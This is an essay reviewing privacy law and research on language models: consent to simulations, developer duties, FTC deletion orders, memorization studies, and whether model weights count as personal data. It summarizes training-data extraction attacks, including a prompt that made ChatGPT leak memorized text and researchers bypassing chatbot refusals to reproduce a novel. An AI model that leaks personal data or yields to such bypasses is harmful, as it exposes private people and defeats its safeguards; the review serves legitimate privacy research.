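A ban would be simpler. In a discussion of digital minds, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, as one example, that governments could prohibit attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. This would cover the former partner's clone even if it made no money. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) argues that people have an interest in controlling such uses, and that the right of publicity cannot account for this interest because courts usually apply that right to advertising and other commerce.

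Read literally, though, the ban would also stop a politician from rehearsing a debate against a model of an opponent, or an employee from asking a chatbot how the boss will react to an email. Both are close to imagining what someone would say, which people do constantly and without permission. Consent would not solve everything either, since a person who agrees to a twin cannot foresee what it will say. Bonagiri and colleagues deal with this by limiting each permission to a purpose and making it revocable, so a designer's twin might draft her emails but would need separate authority to accept a contract. A narrower ban could apply only to people who present a simulation as the real person or use it to make decisions about that person. It would allow the debate rehearsal but would cover Dana's former partner if the clone wrote to her friends in her name.

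## The case for duties on developers instead of individual rights

A right not to be simulated would not help a person until she found out that somebody had simulated her. Most existing and proposed privacy rights have this weakness. To use them, a person has to suspect that a company holds something about her, work out which company, write to it and judge whether the answer is complete. Some scholars conclude that lawmakers should rely less on such rights and more on rules for what companies may and may not do, which would apply whether or not anyone complains.

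### Rights as unpaid work

In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023), Solove compares relying on privacy rights to sending one person with a dagger to fight an army. His main argument is that people lack the time to use these rights. Hundreds or thousands of organizations may hold data about one person, and they keep adding to it, so a file that was correct may be wrong a few months later. He cites an estimate that reading the relevant privacy notices alone would take more than 200 hours a year. People also can't send requests to companies they have never heard of.

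Solove doubts that people would choose well even if they had the time. The benefit of sharing something is immediate, while the risk depends on what others later combine it with. When Dana mentioned hot weather on a forum, she could hardly have weighed the chance of a language model reading the remark years later. Rights also make it easy to blame people who do not use them. California's privacy regulator once bought a newspaper advertisement telling readers "The ball is in your court", and Solove (2024), in *Why Individual Rights Can't Protect Privacy*, objected that people are poorly equipped to protect their own privacy.

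Solove doesn't consider Europeans' use of Google's delisting form a counterexample, because the number of requests is small for the EU's population and Google is only one of the companies a person might need to ask. He would keep individual rights as a backstop but rely more on rules that nobody has to invoke, such as the one that makes American credit bureaus drop most old debts from their reports. He would also require companies to audit their records for accuracy instead of leaving the people described to find the errors.

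### Other people's data

Even with perfect control over her own data, Dana would still be exposed, because companies can learn about her from other people's data. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, imagines a company that sells police a tool for recognizing gang tattoos. Adam, a former gang member, posts labeled photos of his tattoos on a site for tattoo enthusiasts, hoping to help identify other members of the gang. The company buys the site and trains its tool on his photos. Police then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

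If prison staff had photographed Adam against his will, a right to refuse would probably have protected Ben too, since Adam would have used it. But here Adam is content, and Ben has no say. Viljoen calls Adam's dealings with the company a vertical relation and his link to Ben and everyone else with that tattoo a horizontal one. She argues that privacy law deals almost entirely with vertical relations, although horizontal ones are much of why companies want the data. *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) describes the same shift, from "your" data to "information that might be about you".

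Suppose Dana has never written about her health online. One neighbour asks an AI assistant to write a message offering her usual six-monthly lift to the hospital's infusion ward. Another asks it to reschedule the club's summer walk because Dana can't stand the heat. Neither knows what is wrong with her. A thousand strangers have volunteered their diagnoses and daily habits to a research project, and a model trained on their records shows that seven in ten people who have infusions every six months and can't stand heat have multiple sclerosis. If Dana resembles the people in the study, anyone with that model and the neighbours' messages can estimate her chance of having the disease at roughly 70 per cent, compared with well under 1 per cent for the general population. She has no account to delete, and the estimate would barely change if one of the volunteers withdrew.

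Solove uses the board game Clue to show why erasure also fails here. Players find the murderer by eliminating the other suspects. If a company deletes its note that Colonel Mustard is guilty but keeps its notes that the other characters are innocent, anyone can still work out who did it. To protect Mustard, the company would have to turn the others back into suspects, and they would object.

A right to notice has a similar problem. An article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals describes Alice, whose fitness tracker contributes data to a model that finds a raised cancer risk in her postcode. Her neighbour Bob may then face extra questions from an insurer, though he never used the tracker and nobody told him about it. The GDPR requires companies to inform people whose data came from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A company might also have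 to identify Bob before it could warn him, which would make the intrusion worse.

These examples are a strong argument against relying on consent, but a weaker one against rights for the person whom a company judges. Ben could contest his detention, and Dana could contest her premium if somebody told her the reason, as the proposed right to reasonable inferences would require. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data about a population are acceptable. Ben would have a say in those decisions, but he might be outvoted, since a majority could easily approve a database of gang tattoos.

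### A chain of lawful steps

Privacy law also tends to examine one company at a time. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, set out three conditions for what they call a compositional privacy harm:

1. Each step in a chain is lawful on its own.
2. Each step is necessary, so that without it the information would not have reached the place where it did harm.
3. The whole chain takes the information out of the setting where the person shared it, against the norms of that setting or a law that protects the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

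The last condition comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit its original setting, not simply on secrecy.

In their example, X once had cancer and lives in a country that lets survivors withhold an old diagnosis from insurers. X tells a chatbot, with its memory feature on, about a fear that the cancer will return. Later X asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits them, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk. The insurer has no access to the chatbot. The chatbot company has checked that its memory store is secure, and the insurer has checked that its software is accurate and unbiased, but neither has any reason to ask how the answers were written.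 If X complains, the rating traces back to answers that X submitted.

The claim that every step is lawful is doubtful. KC and colleagues concede that reusing what X confided may already break the GDPR's rule against using data for incompatible purposes, and that the insurer may have broken the survivors' law if that law covers indirect signs of cancer. They answer that the chatbot's declared purpose, personalized assistance, is broad enough to include filling in forms, and that the insurer would not know what it had done. The first answer is weak, because the GDPR requires specific consent for most commercial uses of health data, and switching on a memory feature may not count as specific consent. X also had a chance to read the form. An appendix gives a weaker version in which the insurer's system can access the chatbot's memory, which would probably be unlawful by itself.

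Their second condition also suggests a simpler remedy than a new category of harm. If every step is necessary, a rule that blocks any one of them is enough. A legislature could forbid insurers to score indirect signs of a protected diagnosis, or require chatbot companies to keep health notes out of insurance forms. The example makes a stronger case for putting duties on companies than for recognizing a new harm, because X could not have known which company to complain to, or about what. KC and colleagues propose that systems record the setting in which a user shared something and enforce that setting's limits when they retrieve the information later.

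### What companies would owe

Neil Richards and another law professor, Woodrow Hartzog, proposed a general duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would bar companies that people trust with their information from designing products or using the data in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. The duty would suit X well, since an assistant that met it would have left the hospital visits out of the draft or at least pointed them out.

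A duty of loyalty would do much less for Dana. The developer that copied her club's newsletter has no relationship with her, and if a neighbour asks a chatbot to guess her illness, the developer's loyalty to the neighbour is arguably a reason to answer. Another difficulty, which Lina Khan and David Pozen raised in 2019 about a similar proposal, is that directors of American companies owe duties to their shareholders, who profit from the uses of data that loyalty would forbid.

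A duty to test models before release would protect people who are not users. A developer could give a model the opening lines of contact lists and count how often it completes them with real digits, or give it pseudonymous posts and see whether it names an illness, much as Staab and colleagues did with Reddit profiles. Neither test would require anyone to know that Dana exists. The IAPP article recommends regular impact assessments and designs that draw conclusions about groups instead of individuals. But tests mainly find what the testers look for, and both companies in X's story had passed their tests.

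Limits on use would let companies draw many inferences but stop them from acting on those inferences in certain ways. Aggarwal (2024) favours this approach, at least for some industries, because a ban on inference would also sacrifice its future benefits. In *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, a review of Solow-Niederman's article, Ohm (2021) makes the related point that inference can be harmful but can also be science, and that her article leaves much of the problem of separating the two to later work.

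American law already has one such limit. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people, whoever supplied it, but it does not cover life insurance. A similar ban on using inferred diagnoses to price life insurance would protect Dana even when the insurer guessed correctly, a case in which a test of accuracy would not help her. Insurers would reply, with some reason, that customers who conceal illnesses raise the price for everyone else. A limit on use would also not stop a former partner who only wants the information.

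### Orders to delete a model

The strongest sanction so far has come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses under another name. According to the FTC, Everalbum switched on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had built with users' pictures. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement an "important course correction", according to the JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal.

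Deleting the whole model avoids having to remove one person's data from its weights, which nobody can do cleanly. It also takes away what the company gained. That became more important in April 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the FTC could not use its usual route to court to recover money. According to Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026), the agency then signalled that it would rely more on deletion orders. General Motors, Weight Watchers and Amazon are among the companies whose settlements required them to delete data or algorithms (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026).

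These precedents would be hard to apply to a large chatbot. Everalbum had broken promises to its own customers, whereas the developer that copied Dana's posts had promised her nothing. An agency can order the destruction of a face-recognition tool without much public complaint, but it would hesitate to order the destruction of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The threat of such an order might still make developers more careful about what they collect.

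The FTC's enthusiasm for deletion has faded too. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. That day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. The site had given Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested, nearly three million users' photos, with location and other data, and set no restrictions on their use. The settlement forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match to misrepresent their privacy practices, but requires no payment or deletion. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai told the FTC and a member of Congress in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. It is unknown whether copies or derived models survive elsewhere. The FTC accused only the collector,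 so the case closely fits Solow-Niederman's complaint that the law neglects dealings between companies that collect data and companies that process it.

### Who can sue over a risk

Private lawsuits might help when an agency is reluctant to act, but the Supreme Court has restricted them. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold a service that compared only first and last names to flag people as a "potential match" for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Sergio Ramirez, who learned of his flag from a car salesperson, sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. He argued that TransUnion had not taken reasonable care to keep the files accurate.

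In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover damages. Although Congress had given the rest a right to sue, they lacked standing to bring a case in federal court, because a false label that nobody outside the company had seen was not a concrete injury. The Court said that a risk of future harm may support a request for an order to prevent that harm, but not damages unless the harm has occurred or the risk itself has caused some other injury.

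Dana's phone number, stored in a model's weights, resembles the alerts that TransUnion never sent in TransUnion v. Ramirez. If a chatbot gives the number to a stranger, or an insurer raises her premium, she has a better argument for standing. Until then, a federal court would probably dismiss her claim for damages, although a suit at that stage might do the most to prevent the harm. Solove thinks the ruling leaves the duty of accuracy without meaningful force. The majority reasoned that the government, not private plaintiffs, should police a company's general compliance with the law. If so, duties that concern risk, such as testing before release, need a public enforcer.

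The ruling binds only federal courts, though. A state legislature can let people sue in its own courts without proving further injury, as Illinois does for fingerprints and face scans.

### If the agency does nothing

The OkCupid case shows how slow a public enforcer can be. The site handed over the photos in 2014, the FTC opened its investigation after a newspaper report in 2019, and the settlement came in 2026. Part of the delay was OkCupid's doing, since the FTC says the company tried to obstruct the investigation and the agency had to go to court for documents. An enforcer's priorities also change with governments. A review of 2025 published by Mondaq describes the agency's waning attention to the use of personal information for training models. The evidence fits a change of political leadership at least as well as the capture by industry that critics may allege, and the practical result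 for Dana is the same either way.

Individuals have sometimes achieved what agencies did not attempt. Mario Costeja González's complaint about two links gave everyone in the EU a way to have search results removed, and private suits under the Illinois law produced the $650 million Facebook settlement. Solove himself notes that regulators learn of many violations from individual complaints, so an agency enforcing duties without individual rights would know less about what companies were doing.

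Everalbum did not switch on face recognition automatically for users in the European Union or in Illinois, Texas and Washington, all of which had biometric privacy laws. Of the three states, only Illinois let individuals sue, so private suits were not the only legal pressure that worked. But the Illinois law also shows that duties and rights can be combined, because it requires companies to obtain consent and lets any affected person enforce that duty. A legislature that copied this for AI models would need to limit damages from the start, or a developer that trained on millions of people's posts could face a bill far larger than the one that alarmed White Castle.

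## How much personal information can be extracted from models

The trade associations that oppose new rights argue that models seldom repeat a private person's details. If so, Dana has little to fear from a model trained on her club's newsletter, and a filter on its answers could deal with the rare exception. Computer scientists have been testing this claim since at least 2020, and their results vary enormously, partly because they have measured different things.

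### How researchers measure memorization

Researchers usually test for memorization with passages from the training data, often 100 tokens long. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. They usually make the model choose its most probable token at every step, so each passage gives a single yes-or-no result.

A yes-or-no test of whether a model reproduces a training passage can miss text that users could extract. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example involving an open model called Pythia. When it always chose the most probable next token, Pythia followed a training passage for 36 tokens and then departed from it, because the correct next token was only its second most probable choice. The yes-or-no test would therefore have recorded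 the passage as safe. With the kind of randomness that most chatbots use, Pythia reproduced all 50 tokens 16.2 per cent of the time, so a user who repeated the prompt would need about six tries on average to extract the passage.

Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate how likely a passage is to appear at least once in several tries. Suppose a model produces it with probability p on each try. The probability that it fails to appear in one try is 1 − p, and the probability that it fails to appear in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that it appears at least once is therefore:

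1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the chance of extracting the information at least once is about 63 per cent. Someone who asks once will almost certainly see nothing, but a short program that asks 1,000 times will probably succeed. About 3,000 tries would raise the chance to 95 per cent.

The number of tries matters in law because the GDPR's preamble treats people as identifiable if somebody could identify them by means "reasonably likely" to be used, considering cost and time. How that test applies to a model's weights is a separate dispute, but applying it to a rate of one answer in a thousand requires deciding how many tries to allow. Hayes and colleagues do not set a number. They think a developer might tolerate easy extraction of a stock phrase but not of personal details, and they suggest that a company could limit how often each user may ask. Such a limit would not prevent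 accidental exposure, because if a million people each asked once, about a thousand of them would see the passage. Most earlier tests allowed only one try, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

ICLE's lowest figure came from the GPT-2 experiment in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). The researchers searched the web for copies of the model's output, and OpenAI then checked the samples against the training set. Of the 604 confirmed copies, 46 named individuals in text other than news and 32 contained contact details, half for private people and half for businesses. One correctly gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which the person had posted as contact information for a software project.

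Some of the text GPT-2 copied had since disappeared from its original web page. In another sample, GPT-2 combined two unrelated fragments, describing a real 2013 murder but naming a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. Memorization can therefore contribute to false accusations as well as true disclosures.

Developers later trained their models to behave as chat assistants and to refuse some requests, but this did not always stop the models from reproducing training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that the training seemed to work with ordinary prompts, when only 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's output belonged to copied passages of 50 tokens or more. An unusual prompt that made the chatbot drop its conversational style raised the rate of copying about 150-fold. For $200 they collected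 more than 10,000 different passages of training text, which they verified against nine terabytes of public web data.

Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs from their attack on ChatGPT for personal details, and 16.9 per cent contained some that also appeared in web data. The figure applies only to outputs obtained by the attack, and it counts web addresses and social media handles as well as phone numbers. The researchers put the number of identifiable people at "dozens". The attack was specific to the version of ChatGPT they tested, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing.

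Another of their results is more damaging to the industry's argument. They gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages it had already reproduced, as in the usual test, and it completed only 3.5 per cent of them word for word. ICLE's figure of 1 to 4 per cent for recent models comes from the same kind of test. A low score measures only how a chatbot responds to one kind of prompt, and its weights may retain much more.

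### Invented people in the training data

Outsiders cannot tell how often someone's details appeared in a commercial model's training data. *Hubble* avoided this problem by training its own models on data that included biographies of invented people. Each biography gave details such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long random identification number. The study inserted each one between 0 and 256 times, choosing the number at random. The biographies inserted zero times show what a model can get right by guessing.

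Once a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, had seen 16 copies of a biography, the researchers could almost always extract a missing detail by supplying the text that came before it. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers supplied only the person's name. They could extract the random identification number by supplying the rest of the biography, but never from the name alone. They could recover email addresses both ways, so a model may memorize one fact from a page and not another.

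This is fairly reassuring for Dana. A debt collector who can type out the lines before her number probably has the newsletter already, and a stranger probably has only her name. But the researchers also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies. With many repetitions, the larger of these models did better when given only a name than the model trained on identical copies. Real people's details usually appear in varied wording, so tests with identical copies may understate their exposure.

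*Hubble* also tested models trained on inserted chats in which users with random usernames talked about themselves. The models were given a description of one user that was not itself in the training data, and had to pick that user's name from a list of ten. For chats that appeared 64 times, the best model picked the right username 34 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When given a username and asked for the matching description, the models did little better than chance. Dana's forum posts are similar to these chats, but few posts appear 64 times.

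### Whole books

Models can also memorize very long texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download, memorized so much of some books that the researchers could reconstruct one of them from a single opening passage.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots in August and September 2025, using *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the book on request, reproducing 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of it nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8 per cent of the book, but GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4.0 per cent and refused to continue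 after the first chapter. Most experiments with other books yielded 10 per cent or less, and newer models have since replaced the four tested.

Countless websites quote Harry Potter, so these results don't show much about whether a model would reveal a phone number from a club newsletter. They are more useful for judging safeguards. The German trade associations want to rely on filters, but in 2025 two leading chatbots would recite most of a famous copyrighted novel when prompted the right way. A filter for phone numbers might work better, because software can recognize their format, but it would also have to distinguish a private number like Dana's from a business number like a dentist's.

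### Recall or a lucky guess

A model can match its training data by chance, especially if the match is short. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2, an open model, the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages that it had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54 per cent of the passages it had trained on. The chance rate, which they calculated from the new passages, was 1.84 per cent, so the model would have produced about a quarter of the matches without memorizing them. For the next 50 tokens, the match rate was 0.74 per cent and the chance rate was 0.04 per cent.

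Cooper and colleagues conclude that researchers should call a passage memorized only if the model gives it a clearly higher probability than comparable text that was not in its training data. They call it *extractable* only if it would also almost certainly appear within a realistic number of tries. By their measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent would appear word for word within 100,000 tries. Some of the other memorized text is so improbable that a program making a thousand requests a second would need several times the age of the universe to obtain it. A court could therefore reach a very different answer depending on whether it asks what a model contains or what people can extract from it.

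Because personal details are short, a model's guess can easily be mistaken for recall. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages when given the 100 tokens that preceded them in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. Most of these prompts almost gave the answer away, for example by including a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. When the prompt revealed little of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero. When the prompt contained little more than a person's name, about 80 per cent of the correct email addresses were Gmail addresses, most of them built from the name.

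Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated the danger. They are probably right about guessable email addresses, but their models were small by current standards, and they did not try specialized attacks like the one on ChatGPT. When they simply asked the models to list phone numbers, the largest produced 2,074 that were in its training data, though these were only about 0.28 per cent of its attempts and some may have been coincidences. Even a number produced by coincidence rather than memorization can cause harm, since Fernando would have got the same calls from strangers however the chatbots had arrived at his number.

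Other researchers have used the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from the failed energy company. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts an output as a leak only if it matches one of 86,689 email addresses or 27,262 phone numbers known to be in the training data. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) adds a control group of decoy addresses absent from the models' training data. The three models tested, the largest with 671 billion weights, never produced a decoy, which is strong evidence that they had memorized the real addresses they produced.

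The same study found that further training on harmless factual questions containing no personal data made the memorized addresses easier to extract. The models' reasoning and refusals hardly changed, so the usual checks before release would not have revealed the increased risk. This complicates the proposal that developers should test models for leaks, since a model that passes could fail after further training. The finding is based on one collection of emails and one kind of personal detail.

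ICLE is probably right that famous people are more exposed. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama 3.2 about 28 public figures, including actors, athletes and federal judges, and told it not to search the internet. The model gave a precise birthday every time, a consistent email address 58 per cent of the time and a consistent home address 54 per cent of the time. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model can keep repeating an address it made up. But a correct home address could endanger a judge who has received death threats.

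### What raises memorization, and what lowers it

Repetition and model size have the clearest effects on how much can be extracted. Carlini and colleagues found a web document that repeated some links many times. The largest version of GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times. A version about a quarter of its size reproduced half of them, and the smallest reproduced none. The prompt matters too. Given "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with the first 25 digits of pi, but given "pi is 3.14159", it produced 799.

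Companies often train a finished model further on their own documents. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that models can leak personal details from this extra training data, at rates that depend on the language and on the model's size and design. A hospital that trains a model further on its patients' notes should therefore not rely on the developer's tests of the original model.

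The cheapest way to reduce memorization is to remove duplicate documents before training. Researchers widely recommend it, but it doesn't catch a phone number repeated on several otherwise different pages. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of Pythia trained with and without duplicates and found that those trained without them produced slightly more memorized text. This may be because Pythia's developers trained those versions for longer on the smaller collection.

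Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model's weights and adds random noise during training. This mathematically guarantees that the finished model would be nearly the same if that record had been missing. It also slows training and makes the model less accurate, particularly on rare subjects. Ha and colleagues note that developers have used the method for smaller research models such as VaultGemma, but doubt that the main commercial developers will adopt it soon. Carlini and colleagues point out that a guarantee covering each web page separately does not fully protect somebody whose details are on several pages. To protect each person, the developer would have to know which pages concern whom, and web data carry no such labels.

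*Hubble* proposes two other ways to reduce memorization. The first is to train on more text. A model trained on five times as much text memorized the planted material less readily, because each copy was a smaller part of the whole. The second is to put sensitive text early in training. The finished model did not retain material inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more than usual when the material was inserted only in the last quarter. Both methods have drawbacks for privacy. Diluting one person's details means collecting more text, much of it about other people. To put sensitive pages first, a developer has to identify them, and could then leave them out instead.

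### A person mentioned once

None of these experiments shows a large commercial model revealing a private person's phone number that appeared on only one web page. The most direct evidence is reassuring. For biographies that appeared once in the training data of *Hubble*'s larger models, the standard methods of detecting whether a text was used in training did little better than chance.

That result is an average, and there may be exceptions. Carlini and colleagues extracted the usernames of six people from an online conversation that appeared in a single training document. They also recovered random strings from single documents, but each string occurred at least ten times within its document. In the *Hubble* experiments, one copy of a test question was enough to improve a model's accuracy on some tests. A failed extraction does not prove that the model lacks the details, since a different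 prompt might produce them.

Results from small open models may also not apply to commercial ones. Commercial models are much larger, which makes them more likely to memorize a single mention of a person, but they train on much more text, which makes this less likely. It is unknown which effect is stronger in the newest models, because their developers keep the training data secret.

Many people who seem to be mentioned only once are mentioned repeatedly. If Dana's club printed its contact list in every monthly issue for three years, the archive would contain 36 copies of her number. A plumber who signs every forum post with a phone number may have posted it hundreds of times. Both are private individuals, but their risk of having personal information extracted may be much higher than average.

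The developer can best determine what a model retains about Dana. It could search its training data for her number. It could also calculate the probability that the model gives the number after her name, which Hayes and colleagues show takes only one run of the model. Bitkom objected that developers would have to index their data by person, but searching for one number that Dana supplies would not require this. Nasr and colleagues searched terabytes of text for exact matches to check their results on ChatGPT.

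## Whether a trained model counts as personal data in law

A developer could search its training data for Dana's phone number and calculate how likely its model is to give the number after her name. Whether European law can require this depends largely on whether the model's weights count as personal data. If they do, the developer and any company that downloads a copy need a legal ground for keeping them, and Dana has rights over the model itself. If they do not, the GDPR still governs the training and the chatbot's answers, but not the model. European regulators disagree about how to classify the weights, and the closest court rulings are about copyright.

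### Hamburg's argument from tokens

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a 2024 discussion paper by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, makes the fullest official case that a model's weights hold no personal data. In its example, software splits the name of an invented woman, Mia Müller, into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller" before a model processes it. The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", and that "he" sometimes does, as in *Mühe* (German for "effort"). The regulator considers this a pattern of the German language, not information about Mia Müller.

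The European Court of Justice has held that IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers can be personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority reasons that each of these points to a particular person, or to something belonging to one, whereas tokens and weights do not. On this reasoning, extraction experiments cannot show that a model is personal data, because information that does not relate to a person is not personal data, no matter how skilled the people examining it are.

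Hamburg's data protection regulator also considers attacks that try to extract personal data from a model. It notes that a model may produce a real person's details by chance, and that an attacker needs expertise, as well as the training data to check whether an answer is genuine. Some attacks may also break German law, and the EU's Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and do not take disproportionate effort. The regulator concludes that people's rights cover what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, but not the model, and that a company may lawfully use a model whose developer broke the law in training it. Denmark's regulator had reached a similar view of models in 2023 by comparing them to statistical reports.

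The argument from tokens would also imply that a text file contains no personal data. A text file stores Mia Müller's name as a number for each letter, and none of those numbers identifies anybody. The file is about her because software can turn the numbers back into her name. Software cannot recover most of a model's training text this way, and Hamburg is right that no key restores all of it. But Dana is worried about one line, and the right prompt recovers a line the model has memorized.

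The argument that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort was already weak in 2024. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues had extracted more than 10,000 passages of training text from ChatGPT for $200. Although a scientist needs the training data to confirm that an extracted phone number is genuine, someone like a debt collector can check it by calling.

Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, argue that a model is personal data if it has memorized personal data that somebody could reasonably extract. They reply to Hamburg's data protection authority that information can be personal data under the GDPR whatever its format, since an MP3 file can be personal data although nobody can read it unaided. The Danish regulator compared models to statistical reports, and they reply that a user can enter a person's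 name into a model and get an answer, which is impossible with a report. They add that inaccurate information can still be personal data, as a blurred photograph can still identify someone.

Nolte and colleagues also ran an experiment on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. They used an editing tool to change the weights so that the model would complete "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Macron" instead of "Trump". The edit worked for that sentence and left an unrelated answer about the Eiffel Tower unchanged, but a differently worded question still produced "Trump". They conclude that the model stores personal data that people can edit. This is a fair reply to the claim that weights hold only patterns of language. But the name of a US president is among the most repeated facts on the web, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model stores about a private person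 such as a nurse.

If Nolte and colleagues are right, uploading, downloading or sharing such a model would count as processing personal data and would need a legal ground. A university researcher who put one online could be a controller, and the most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. Nolte and colleagues accept that this would be difficult in practice, but they do not think the difficulty of applying a law shows that it does not apply.

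### The European board's test

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, for a common answer. The board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and someone may be able to extract it.

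Under the board's test, a model is anonymous only if there is at most an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the weights, or would obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must assess each model separately and consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

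Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. A developer could show that its model almost never reveals private people's details and still fail because it reveals a phone number that one plumber put in hundreds of forum posts. The board accepts that filtering a model's answers reduces the chance of getting personal data through queries, but it also wants regulators to consider people with direct access to the weights, whom a filter does not stop. This weakens the German trade associations' case for filtering the answers and exempting the weights.

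A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. If its documents do not convince a regulator, the regulator may find that the developer has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. Some models cannot count as anonymous because of what they are designed to do, such as one trained on a person's voice recordings to mimic that voice.

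The weak point of the test is the word "insignificant". The board mentions probabilistic extraction but doesn't specify a number of attempts, although the result of an extraction test can depend on that number. Two regulators could therefore apply the same test to the same model and reach different conclusions.

Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, opened a public consultation in July 2025 to find out how the test would work in practice (BfDI, 2025). It started from the position that models can reproduce personal information from their training data. IAPP's *The stakes of data memorization in AI models* quotes the regulator's view that "complete anonymization of AI models is generally not reliably possible".

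Two of the regulator's officials, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), reported the results in January 2026 in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. Of the 30 responses, a sixth said that models are always anonymous, a sixth said that they never are, and two thirds wanted the risk assessed in each case. Two public bodies took opposite sides. One treats language models as not anonymous, on the grounds that the conditions for anonymity are hardly realistic in practice. The other considers a mathematical model anonymous by its nature, which Bortnikov and Gosten say contradicts the EDPB's opinion. More than half the responses came from business, so the figures are a better guide to the points in dispute than to which view is prevailing.

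In late December 2025 the regulator issued guidance for federal authorities, according to MLex's *German guidance on public authorities’ AI use issued by data protection officer* (2025). heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner publishes guide for AI and data protection* reports that the guidance lists memorization among the problems with language models and recommends removing names, phone numbers and tax numbers before training. The law firm Loschelder's *Handreichung der BfDI* (2026) adds that authorities should use smaller models where possible to reduce the risk of memorization. Under Hamburg's thesis, memorization is no reason to prefer a smaller model. A federal ministry and a company in Hamburg that download the same model could therefore get different advice.

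### The same data in different hands

In September 2025 the European Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The agency had the list matching codes to names, but Deloitte did not. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would see their comments.

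The Court held that the same information can be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each could reasonably do to identify the person. The agency still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and they were plainly personal data for the agency then.

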